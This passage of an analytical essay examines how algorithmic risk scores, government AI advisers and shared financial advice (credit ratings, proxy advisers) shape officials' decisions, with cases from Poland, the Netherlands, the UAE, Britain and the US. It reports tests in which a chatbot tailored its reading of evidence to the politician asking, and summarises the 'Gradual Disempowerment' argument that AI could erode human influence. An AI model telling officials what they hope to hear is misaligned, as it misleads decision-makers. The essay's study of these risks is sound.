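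Blame also discourages officials from overriding a system. Suppose a clerk is penalized five times as heavily for wrongly departing from the system as for wrongly following it. If she cares only about blame, she will depart from it only when she is more than 83% sure it is wrong, because at 83% a one-in-six chance of the heavy penalty is as bad as a five-in-six chance of the light one. With equal penalties, she would depart whenever she was more than 50% sure. The unequal penalties therefore lead her to follow the system even when she is 70% sure it is wrong.

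The fear of supervisors in Polish job centres fits this account. In American courts, fear of blame often gives judges a reason to depart from the risk score. Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may turn against a judge if a defendant she released commits a crime, but may never hear about the harmless people she locked up. Kentucky elects its trial judges, so they take a risk with their careers when they follow a default of release. In New Jersey, governors appoint the judges, and two successive governors had backed a bail reform that included risk scores. Jail populations there fell sharply after the reform. The contrast suggests that blame may affect whether judges follow the score, though New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time.

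A score can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. In Virginia, the score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically, since they could point to it if the offender committed another crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) tests this more directly by comparing Kentucky bail cases with and without a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient, which Albright takes as a sign that they made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. Field evidence therefore supports the role of blame more strongly than that of the written reason, but whether blame moves officials towards the system depends on what the system recommends and who is watching.

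### Fewer staff and fading skills

Staffing can limit discretion even if officials' attitudes don't change. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on claims, and a claim takes 40 minutes to decide from scratch. Together they can decide 90 claims a day. With software a claim takes 10 minutes, so the manager keeps only four caseworkers. They have a combined 24 hours a day for the same 90 claims. If they spend 10 minutes on each claim they decide with the software, they have time to decide at most 18 from scratch and have to rely on the software for the other 72.

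The Polish evidence supports only part of this account. Clerks did lack time, but job centres were short of staff before the software arrived, and some of the people who helped design it saw it as a way to cope. It is therefore still a conjecture that such systems lead to staff cuts that then make the systems impossible to abandon. Poland did abandon its system, after 44% of job centres had said in a government evaluation that it was useless in their daily work.

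Skills may also fade when people stop using them. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

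This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Doctors at the centres also performed 734 examinations with AI in the later period, which raised the total from 795 to 1,382. Heavier workloads may have made them hurry, and the patients may have differed too. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less vigilant when the software was off. The result is a good reason to measure unaided performance in other jobs. But spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task, and we can't infer from the study how quickly a caseworker would lose the ability to judge a claim.

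### Choices made before the case arrives

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky popularised the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers and caseworkers, who in effect make policy by how they handle individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers move this power to the people who design the systems. Their examples included Dutch student grants. Officials had once judged applications from paper files, then worked through questions on a screen, and finally left routine cases to the computer. An official no longer had to decide what a vague rule meant for a particular student, because a designer had already decided for all students. Bovens and Zouridis worried that the designers were doing something close to legislating, without the controls that apply to a parliament or a court.

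The Polish job-centre system is unusually well documented because a watchdog group went to court to obtain its questionnaire and scoring rules. The statute required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider but did not weight them. The software scored answers from 0 to 8 points. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Offering to work without a contract counted as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written employment contract.

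Internal ministry reports also show that the designers tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the second group and 20% in each of the others, though in use the first group turned out far smaller. The designers later raised the target for the second group to 70%, which they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament did not know about these targets. A clerk who accepted the software's result was carrying out a decision about how to share a limited budget, even though the result looked like an assessment of the individual.

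Poland also complicates Bovens and Zouridis's account of who gains power. Ministry officials and job-centre staff wrote the questions and settled the first version of the scoring, and a statistician later adjusted the formula. The job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry couldn't simply tell clerks how to treat people, but it controlled their software. Discretion passed from local clerks to senior officials in the capital. Virginia's choice of the lowest-risk 25% was just as much a policy decision, but the legislature had openly asked for that figure.

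The best-known case is the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government. Since 2013, the tax authority had used a risk model that raised the risk scores of claimants with foreign nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who reviewed a high-scoring claim received no information about why it scored high. The authority stopped payments to many families and demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a small error on a form. A parliamentary inquiry condemned this treatment of families in December 2020.

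The algorithm was only one cause of the harm in the Dutch case. It affected whom the authority checked, but many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies instead. The authority treated the people it caught harshly because officials had read the law as requiring full repayment, which left them no room for leniency. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019.

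### When the system's job grows

The record leaves little doubt that systems' remits widen. RisCanvi's designers first intended it for prisoners convicted of violent crimes. Most prisoners had committed less serious offences, so the designers added a ten-question version for everyone and kept the full 43-question version for violent offenders and others who seemed to need a closer look. Kentucky's score was optional at first and later became compulsory, and Virginia's expanded from a pilot to the whole state. The United Arab Emirates is also moving from AI that advises to AI agents that act.

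Giving a system a wider role doesn't always reduce officials' discretion. Kentucky's judges returned to their old release rates even though the score was compulsory. The danger is greater if a system's role grows faster than the evidence about how well it works. When AlgorithmWatch examined RisCanvi, the prisons were using its third version, but the only public data on its performance came from the 2014 report. Prisoners would also find it very hard to appeal against a rating, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises this kind of formal human control, which many governments rely on.

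### Does competition push people out?

These cases concern single agencies, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar changes across a whole society could leave people with almost no influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper starts from the claim that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work, since a state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from doing it, and institutions can more easily ignore their votes and complaints too.

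Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to shift discretion from people to AI systems, which they think will eventually make better and faster decisions about matters such as investment and supplies. A company that insists on close human oversight would then lose business to one that doesn't. States would face similar pressure from rival states, and would also be tempted by lower costs and by AI administrators that never challenge authority. Politicians might still vote on laws while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so those skills could disappear before AI is ready to take over.

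Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. People could be richer than they are now and still have little say. In the worst case, they lose the ability to secure even basic necessities.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this argument treats technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely adjusted. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out how people organise, fight back and change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. What happened to Poland's system supports him. A watchdog group forced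 the ministry to publish the scoring rules, the national audit office found that the system could lead to discrimination, and the human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the system's legal basis was unconstitutional, and the government scrapped it.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask whether people would notice the trend and coordinate to stop it, and reply that power in one area can be used to gain power in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would protect those workers. This is a plausible reason why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it usually would.

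Competition also varies widely between institutions. An investment fund can lose clients to a faster rival, and an army can lose a war. But a job centre in Kraków can't lose its claimants to one in Berlin, and defendants don't choose a court because its judges follow risk scores. These institutions face pressure from tight budgets instead, which a legislature can relieve. The argument is therefore more convincing for finance and defence than for courts and welfare offices.

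It also assumes that human checking mostly slows an institution down. That would be true if AI systems were better than people at nearly everything, including recognising their own mistakes. Until then, an institution that sends the right cases to a person can make fewer errors than one that accepts every recommendation, and so may win customers or avoid lawsuits. Competition would then favour selective checking, though it would still put institutions with useless checks at a disadvantage.

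A different objection is that people could use their own AI systems to defend their interests, if those systems reliably do what their users want. A citizen with a capable adviser might understand a benefits decision or a draft law better than she does today. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because the institutions around it may still reward outcomes that are bad for people. For example, a tax office's AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still help the office ignore taxpayers.

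The evidence from risk scores can't settle the dispute, because these systems did one narrow job and none was clearly better than the officials who used it. The larger argument is still a conjecture about much more capable and more widely used systems. Better systems may also meet less resistance. By the end, 80% of Polish job centres thought the profiling system needed to change, and many unemployed people had complained about their results. A system that clerks and claimants found helpful would have had far fewer opponents, even if it took over more of the clerks' decisions.

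## What does AI advice change for ministers and legislators?

Cabinets and parliaments decide on policies and laws mostly from papers that other people have prepared, so an AI system can influence them by summarising those papers or helping to write them. Governments reveal much less about this than about the risk scores that job centres and courts used to assess individuals. Most of the evidence comes from official announcements, freedom of information answers and interviews, and very little of it shows whether AI changed any decision.

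### The adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone further than most countries in giving AI a formal place at the top of government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, a Middle East AI News article written with the help of AI, reports that the system has been on federal boards since January, but gives no example of its advice.

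In April 2026 the government set a much broader target, for half of its sectors, services and operations to use agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of actions on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister describing the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which goes well beyond advice. He also said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they made the change.

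The cabinet then launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, on 2 September. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, says the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject that comes before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each subject. The system also monitors whether departments carry out the decisions.

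A cabinet has good reasons to want AI advice. On 25 November the Emirati cabinet considered an AI strategy, a pricing mechanism for biodiesel, a national genetic database, a charter for children's culture, a law on pesticides and an air services agreement with Ecuador, among many other items, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). No minister knows all of these subjects. Yaser Alshehhi, one of three Emirati experts quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), says a key capability of the AI adviser is connecting a decision's effects across sectors, such as how a transport policy could affect the economy and sustainability. The adviser may well be better informed about biodiesel prices than the minister who defers to it.

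But the same system also advises the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Normally, a second group of ministers might catch what the first missed. If the same 32 advisers analyse a proposal for both groups, the second analysis is much less likely to add anything.

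### What the government hasn't explained

The official announcements don't describe any discussion in which ministers used the adviser. It isn't clear whether ministers read its recommendation before or after their own departments' advice, whether it ever recommends rejecting a proposal, or how often they have overruled it. The announcements also don't explain how it relates to the National AI System that was due to join the cabinet in January.

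In its report of the launch, WAM said the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". This should protect ministers from invented facts and unreliable websites, but it also gives whoever approves the set a good deal of control over the agenda. If the set includes the economy ministry's forecasts and leaves out a university's more pessimistic ones, every recommendation will reflect that choice, and a minister who reads only the recommendation won't know about it.

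On the day it launched the adviser, the cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions, meant to speed up decisions and keep work from being interrupted. The software might only draft the formal text after ministers have decided. Or it might prepare decisions between meetings for ministers to approve, perhaps separately. This second arrangement would remove the discussion in which they might hear each other's doubts.

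Experts from a government programme told WAM that the adviser would support ministers without replacing their judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. A few days after the launch, the council's chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, described a larger role for AI. He wanted agentic AI "to shape policies and decisions", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

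The government has continued to expand the programme. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026) reports that in October the council discussed a phased rollout of AI agents and projects in "regulatory intelligence and strategic government work". The strategy the cabinet approved in November repeats the 50% target and adds plans to train 80,000 federal employees. It also aims to cut the time needed to develop government strategies by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%. Quality and accuracy are much harder to measure than time, and WAM's report doesn't explain how the government will measure them. Departments under pressure to meet both targets will probably find it easier to show that they have become faster.

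Ministers may also hesitate to question the adviser if the prime minister judges them on how quickly they adopt AI. This is a guess about incentives, because the April target mainly concerns services and operations, and no minister is reported to have got into trouble for ignoring a recommendation.

Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has its own government and a separate AI system, which its Executive Council first used at a meeting in September. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the software analysed proposals, wrote executive summaries and supplied information during the discussion, and every output can be traced to its source documents. At that meeting the crown prince approved a plan to expand a nursery programme from 3,253 children to 12,000 places by 2029. Traceable summaries would let a council member confirm that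 a figure about nurseries came from the department's file. They would be less help if the file also contained a warning about a shortage of trained staff and the summary left it out, because the member can trace only what the summary includes.

### Reading 50,000 responses in two hours

British officials working on an independent review of the water industry used an in-house AI tool called Consult to sort over 50,000 responses into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The government estimates that using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of manual work a year.

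Those 22 hours amount to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response. At a minute each, they could have read 1,320, or 2.6% of the total. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often the tool makes a mistake. If 10% of the responses in the sample were under the wrong theme, the true figure would probably be between 8 and 12%. The sample is much worse for finding rare points. If 25 of the 50,000 responses described the same unusual flaw in the plan, there would be about an even chance that the sample contained none of them.

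Reading every response would take one person more than 800 hours at the same speed, and tired readers also misclassify responses. So using Consult and reading a sample may be better than what a small team could do before a deadline. But a consultation is meant both to measure what most people think, which the tool seems well suited to, and to let someone with special knowledge point out a problem that officials have missed, for which one response can be more useful than the other 49,999.

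Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check that the themes and sentiment are accurate. She also wants governments to declare when and how they use AI in this work. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries about people gaming the process, since anyone can now use AI to produce objections in bulk. A tool that counts themes will make a view look popular if someone has generated 5,000 letters expressing it.

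Legislatures also have large amounts of text to read. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and to flag those that may have been filed only to delay a vote. This saves staff a lot of reading, though two almost identical amendments can still differ in whether a minister "may" or "must" act. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a system that analyses and classifies legislative material, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for writing first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

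AI can also help legislators catch human mistakes. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation. The errors had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to use AI to check bills. Finding loopholes suits AI because a lawyer can read the clause it flags and check whether the loophole exists.

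### An act of parliament and a retired chatbot

British officials may have used AI to help write legislation. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that text from a large language model has gone into an act of parliament. It describes officials reading a newspaper story in April 2025 about the UAE's plans to be the first country to write laws with AI. One of them told Dunn that they were tempted to reply, "We got there first," but decided to keep quiet.

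Dunn doesn't name the official, and the claim is hard to assess without knowing which act or passage the official meant. A model-written definition that lawyers then checked would matter much less than a model-written power to fine people. Parliament also had to pass the act, though members presumably didn't know that a model had written part of it. Dunn's report is credible evidence that officials have used AI in drafting, but it doesn't show that AI changed what the law does.

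It is also unclear whether AI affected the outcome of the government's 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets. Dunn reports that officials used AI to analyse the departments' bids, and he concludes that foreign-made software now helps decide how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. He may be right, but "analyse" could mean anything from checking sums to ranking bids, and he doesn't identify a department that got more or less money as a result.

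Other uses are better documented. The British government built a chatbot for its officials, called Redbox, that could summarise documents or present information as a note for the cabinet. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that Redbox had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat free.

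Retiring Redbox was easy because officials had something else to use. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. British officials went on asking AI for summaries and only the supplier changed, whereas Poland's scores stopped when it scrapped its profiling software. The switch also made the British government more dependent on foreign companies.

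### Ministers who don't use chatbots officially

Ministers' own use of chatbots is harder to trace. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. Marsh describes seven fairly simple ones, including why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts Kyle should appear on. The government later rejected other people's requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

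Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025, according to a freedom of information answer reported by Tech.eu. Both have used AI privately, Narayan for what he called "core research". The request dates from April 2026, so the answer may not describe current practice. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* indicates that Andy Burnham was leading the government by December.

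An official answer of this kind may reveal little. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, then asked the ministry for his prompts. The ministry replied that Wildberger had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

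Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this as private use. But if a digital minister spends five to ten hours a week organising his thoughts, some of them are very likely to be about digital policy. The distinction matters because the public can request only official records. Marsh received a similar answer about the research minister, Dorothee Bär, and was still waiting for one about the chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Merz has said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its output astonishing, even down to the wording.

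Wildberger's method has some merit because he starts with his own ideas, as the doctors in the experiments did, and reconsiders them at each round. The chatbot has most influence through the two or three extra ideas, because they add options that nobody in his department proposed, and some of these may be very good.

Ministers who never use a chatbot can still receive its advice through the officials who write to them. A British government spokesperson told Tech.eu that Kendall and Narayan didn't use chatbots for their ministerial work, but that the government used AI tools "to support the work that they direct". Dunn's interviews suggest that this includes summarising ministers' briefings. Asking ministers about their own chatbot use therefore misses much of AI's influence on them.

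### Telling the chatbot who is asking

Some training and guidance for officials recommends adding context to a prompt, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer. Marsh and his colleague Michele Loi tested the effect of adding such context. In one test, they asked a large language model to reply to two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One was supposedly from the office of Saskia Esken of Germany's centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said the sender wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainties.

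The model's answer to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its answer to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both answers came with "medium" confidence.

Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But Esken's email supported strong rules, while Merz's expressed concern about the burden on business, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the opinion. The instructions had also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The problem would be much the same in a real ministry, because a request from a minister's office usually shows both who is asking and what they hope to hear. The politicians also wouldn't see each other's replies.

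In another test, Marsh and Loi asked the model to rate an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland from 0 to 1, changing only the organisation named as its source. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The model treated the foundation as an implausible source for the argument and lowered the score.

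Marsh and Loi had asked how strong the argument was, and its wording had not changed. Doubting the attribution is reasonable, since somebody may have misquoted the foundation, but a misquotation would not make the argument weaker. The model treated the change of mind as a weakness, whereas many people, as Marsh points out, would find an argument more convincing if it had persuaded a former opponent. An official who asked the model to pick out the strongest submissions might miss those in which an organisation had gone against its usual position.

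These tests are small, and Marsh calls them initial research that can't establish how often such changes happen. Other variations of the same kind made no difference, and in some cases the chatbot recognised that the prompt was pushing it to support a particular assumption. Marsh and Loi had to invent their prompts because governments have released so few real ones. A single pair of ratings also can't show how much the score would vary by chance if they ran the same prompt twice. The examples do show that these effects can occur in realistic requests, which is a reason for a ministry to run the same test on its own system with a few hundred of its own prompts.

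### Did a chatbot write the tariffs?

After President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out that the rates followed a simple formula. They then found that several chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, and some concluded that the administration had got it from a chatbot.

Marsh introduces the subject with this case but concedes that it can't be proved. The formula divided America's trade deficit in goods with a country by its goods imports from that country, then halved the result. If America imported $100 billion of goods from a country and exported $40 billion to it, the deficit was $60 billion and the tariff was 30%. Someone who wanted a single rule for every country and had only trade figures could easily have come up with this without AI. Chatbots learn from what people have written, so a match between a chatbot's answer and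 an official's may mean only that the formula is an obvious shortcut. Drafts or chat records from the people who calculated the rates could settle the question. Without them, the tariffs are poor evidence that AI has influenced a major decision.

The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried serious risks. If officials did take it from a chatbot, either they saw the warnings and went ahead, or the warnings were lost before the formula reached the president. Losing the warnings would be an ordinary paperwork failure that could happen in any government.

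### From 50,000 responses to one page

Suppose the ministry with the flood-defence fund holds a public consultation and gets 50,000 responses. Twenty-five come from engineers who warn that the pumps in the plan would fail during a power cut. A sorting tool files these under "maintenance", with 3,000 complaints about blocked drains. An official asks a large language model to turn the 40-page analysis of the responses into a four-page submission, which mentions that some respondents raised concerns about maintenance. The minister's office asks for a single page, and maintenance is dropped because it is a minor theme. The minister then asks a chatbot what she should ask her officials. The chatbot has only that page to work from, so it suggests no questions about the pumps.

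An official who checked every document in this chain for false statements would find none. Summaries written by people also leave things out. If three successive summaries each keep 80% of the important reservations, only about half reach the minister, whoever writes them. But a person who cuts 40 pages to four has to read all 40, and may remember the engineers' objection when the minister asks what the worst one was. If every official in the chain has read only what a model produced, nobody in the room can answer her.

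Marsh warns that chatbot answers may pass from officials to their seniors and then to ministers without anyone having considered the trade-offs. He adds that officials who ask chatbots similar questions may get similar answers, which then look like a consensus.

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that a language model has little insight into the unspoken side of government, such as which officials and ministers are really making a decision and what they think. Officials will therefore still be needed to get a policy through. They may spend more time on this and less on reading the file, in which case the minister's advisers will know who objects to a plan but not whether it would work.

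AI could also shorten the chain. If the minister could search the original responses herself, she might ask for the most serious technical objection raised by fewer than a hundred people and see the engineers' warning within a minute. A minister in 1990 could not have done this. She would need access to the responses as well as the summary, and she would have to suspect that the summary had left something out.

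## What does shared advice do to financial decisions?

Banks and investment funds took advice from the same few firms long before any of them used an LLM. Three agencies account for about 95% of outstanding credit ratings in the United States, and two firms have more than 90% of the market for advice on how shareholders should vote. Their clients are free to disagree with them. Researchers have studied both industries for years, so there is better evidence about them than about financial AI.

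### An opinion that sets the cost of a loan

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA the highest. Legally, it is an opinion, and rating agencies have defended their ratings in American courts as free speech. An investor who thinks a rating is wrong can often ignore it.

Regulators gradually gave financial firms more reason to rely on credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, let stockbrokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, which at first were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other US regulators followed, and according to the Office of Financial Research's *Replacing Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016), regulators used ratings for many years to set investment standards and the amount of capital banks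 had to hold.

The Basel II agreement of 2004, negotiated by bank regulators from the major economies, spread this approach internationally. Under its standard method, a bank lending $100 million to a company needed $1.6 million of capital if the company had a AAA rating and $12 million if its rating was below BB−. A banker who distrusted the AAA rating could still refuse the loan. But one who thought an agency had been too harsh on the second company had to find seven and a half times as much capital to act on that view. (Large banks could get permission to use their own models instead.)

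The rating agencies made their most damaging mistakes on mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, with the lowest layers taking the first losses. The top layer was safe unless many borrowers defaulted together, and the agencies assumed in their models that a steep nationwide fall in house prices was very unlikely. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

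Banks, insurers and pension funds that relied on the ratings had all made the same mistaken assumption. When the downgrades came, many had to raise capital or sell assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further and helped cause the forecast losses.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. Basel II had barely taken effect, and American banks were responding to a 2001 US rule that required $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary home loans but only $1.6 million against the same amount of AAA securities made from such loans. Some bankers may have bought AAA securities without believing the ratings, because the securities paid a little more than safer ones and required just as little capital. A rating could therefore change what a bank bought even if nobody there believed it.

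### Taking ratings out of the rules

In 2010 Congress ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. The ban soon delayed American adoption of new international capital rules, which relied on ratings, according to HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*.

Removing the references to credit ratings took more than a decade. The Federal Reserve reported in 2011 that most of the references in its rules were in capital requirements (Orrick, *Section 939A*). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, was still deleting references in 2018 (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC to Remove References to Credit Ratings from International Banking Regulations*). In June 2023 the SEC replaced ratings in Regulation M, a rule against market manipulation, with a standard based on credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), then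 an SEC commissioner, supported the change as a way to carry out section 939A.

To replace ratings, regulators wrote their own definitions of creditworthiness, required models, or hired outside firms other than rating agencies. The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) finds difficulties with each approach. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A didn't cover, had already hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on insurers' home-mortgage securities, and then BlackRock for commercial-mortgage securities, so insurers relied on one firm's estimates for each type of security instead of sharing several agencies' ratings.

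Mollengarden argues in a law-review note that section 939A didn't match the problem Congress wanted to solve. Congress was worried that investors relied too heavily on credit ratings, but it responded by making regulators remove references to ratings from their rules. Investors can keep using ratings after those references are gone. Many funds' own investment policies still mention ratings, and regulators outside the United States still use them to set bank capital requirements.

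The fate of Congress's technology office suggested that expert advice lasts when a procedure requires it. But credit ratings are still used after many of the rules requiring them were removed, so a requirement can't be the only thing that keeps an adviser in business. Investors also need a quick way to compare thousands of bonds. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) lists the lack of a universally accepted alternative among the main difficulties of the reform.

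### Who decides how shareholders vote?

A large fund manager may own shares in thousands of companies, and each company asks its shareholders to vote on directors, executive pay and sometimes a merger. Proxy advisers study these proposals and recommend how to vote. The two main firms are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a January 2026 speech, the director of the SEC's investment management division conceded that past SEC actions may have led managers to see proxy advisers as a legally safe choice and the cheapest way to vote on everything. The director was speaking in a personal capacity. Many managers make the adviser's recommendations their default votes, which go through unless someone makes the effort to override them.

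Proxy advisers often recommend against proposals that then get little shareholder support, but that doesn't prove influence, because a terrible pay plan might put off the adviser and the shareholders independently. In a study they sent to the SEC, Malenko and Shen (2018) addressed this problem by comparing companies on either side of a cutoff used by the proxy adviser ISS. For votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay closely only if its shareholder returns over both one and three years were below the median for its industry. Companies just below the cutoff were much like those just above it, but ISS recommended against the pay plan at about 25% of those just below and 10% of those just above.

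Malenko and Shen estimate that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. Being on one side of the line rather than the other led to a negative recommendation for only 15 companies in 100, so the estimate implies that average support fell by just under 4 points at the line. There was no such drop in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, which makes it more likely that the recommendations caused the earlier drop.

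Companies often change their pay practices when more than 20% of votes go against them, so 25 points is a large effect. The effect was larger where more shareholders were institutions with small or short-lived holdings, which gain little from doing their own research. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this pattern. Strictly, the estimate applies only to pay votes near the cutoff in those two years, though simpler comparisons give similar figures for other companies and later years.

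Other estimates are lower. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, found that an ISS recommendation shifts 6 to 10% of votes in director elections, after allowing for other factors that matter to investors. They attribute much of ISS's influence to its gathering information that subscribers consider important. ISS argued in 2012 that its recommendations match votes because many investors share its principles.

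Shared principles can't explain Malenko and Shen's result, because the companies on either side of the line were alike. Those principles could still explain where ISS's policies come from. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) models an adviser that aims for its customers' average preference, giving more weight to those who care most about their voting reputation. In the model, socially responsible funds, which advertise their voting records, pull the advice towards their own views.

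Many funds also tell the adviser what to recommend. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used data from a major proxy adviser and found that 80% of funds receive customised recommendations. These differ from the standard ones on more than 20% of ballots, according to ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice*. A fund that always follows its customised advice may therefore be applying a policy it wrote itself.

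Shared advice can make a shareholder vote less accurate even when the advice is better than each fund's own research. *Proxy Advisory Firms*, a theoretical study in The Journal of Finance, analyses how shareholders can rely too much on such advice and vote too much alike. Suppose eleven funds with equal stakes vote on a merger. If each does its own research and is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all follow an adviser who is right 80% of the time, each fund will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 80% of the time. One fund can't fix this by going back to its own research, because the other ten would outvote it.

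### Washington, the states and JPMorgan

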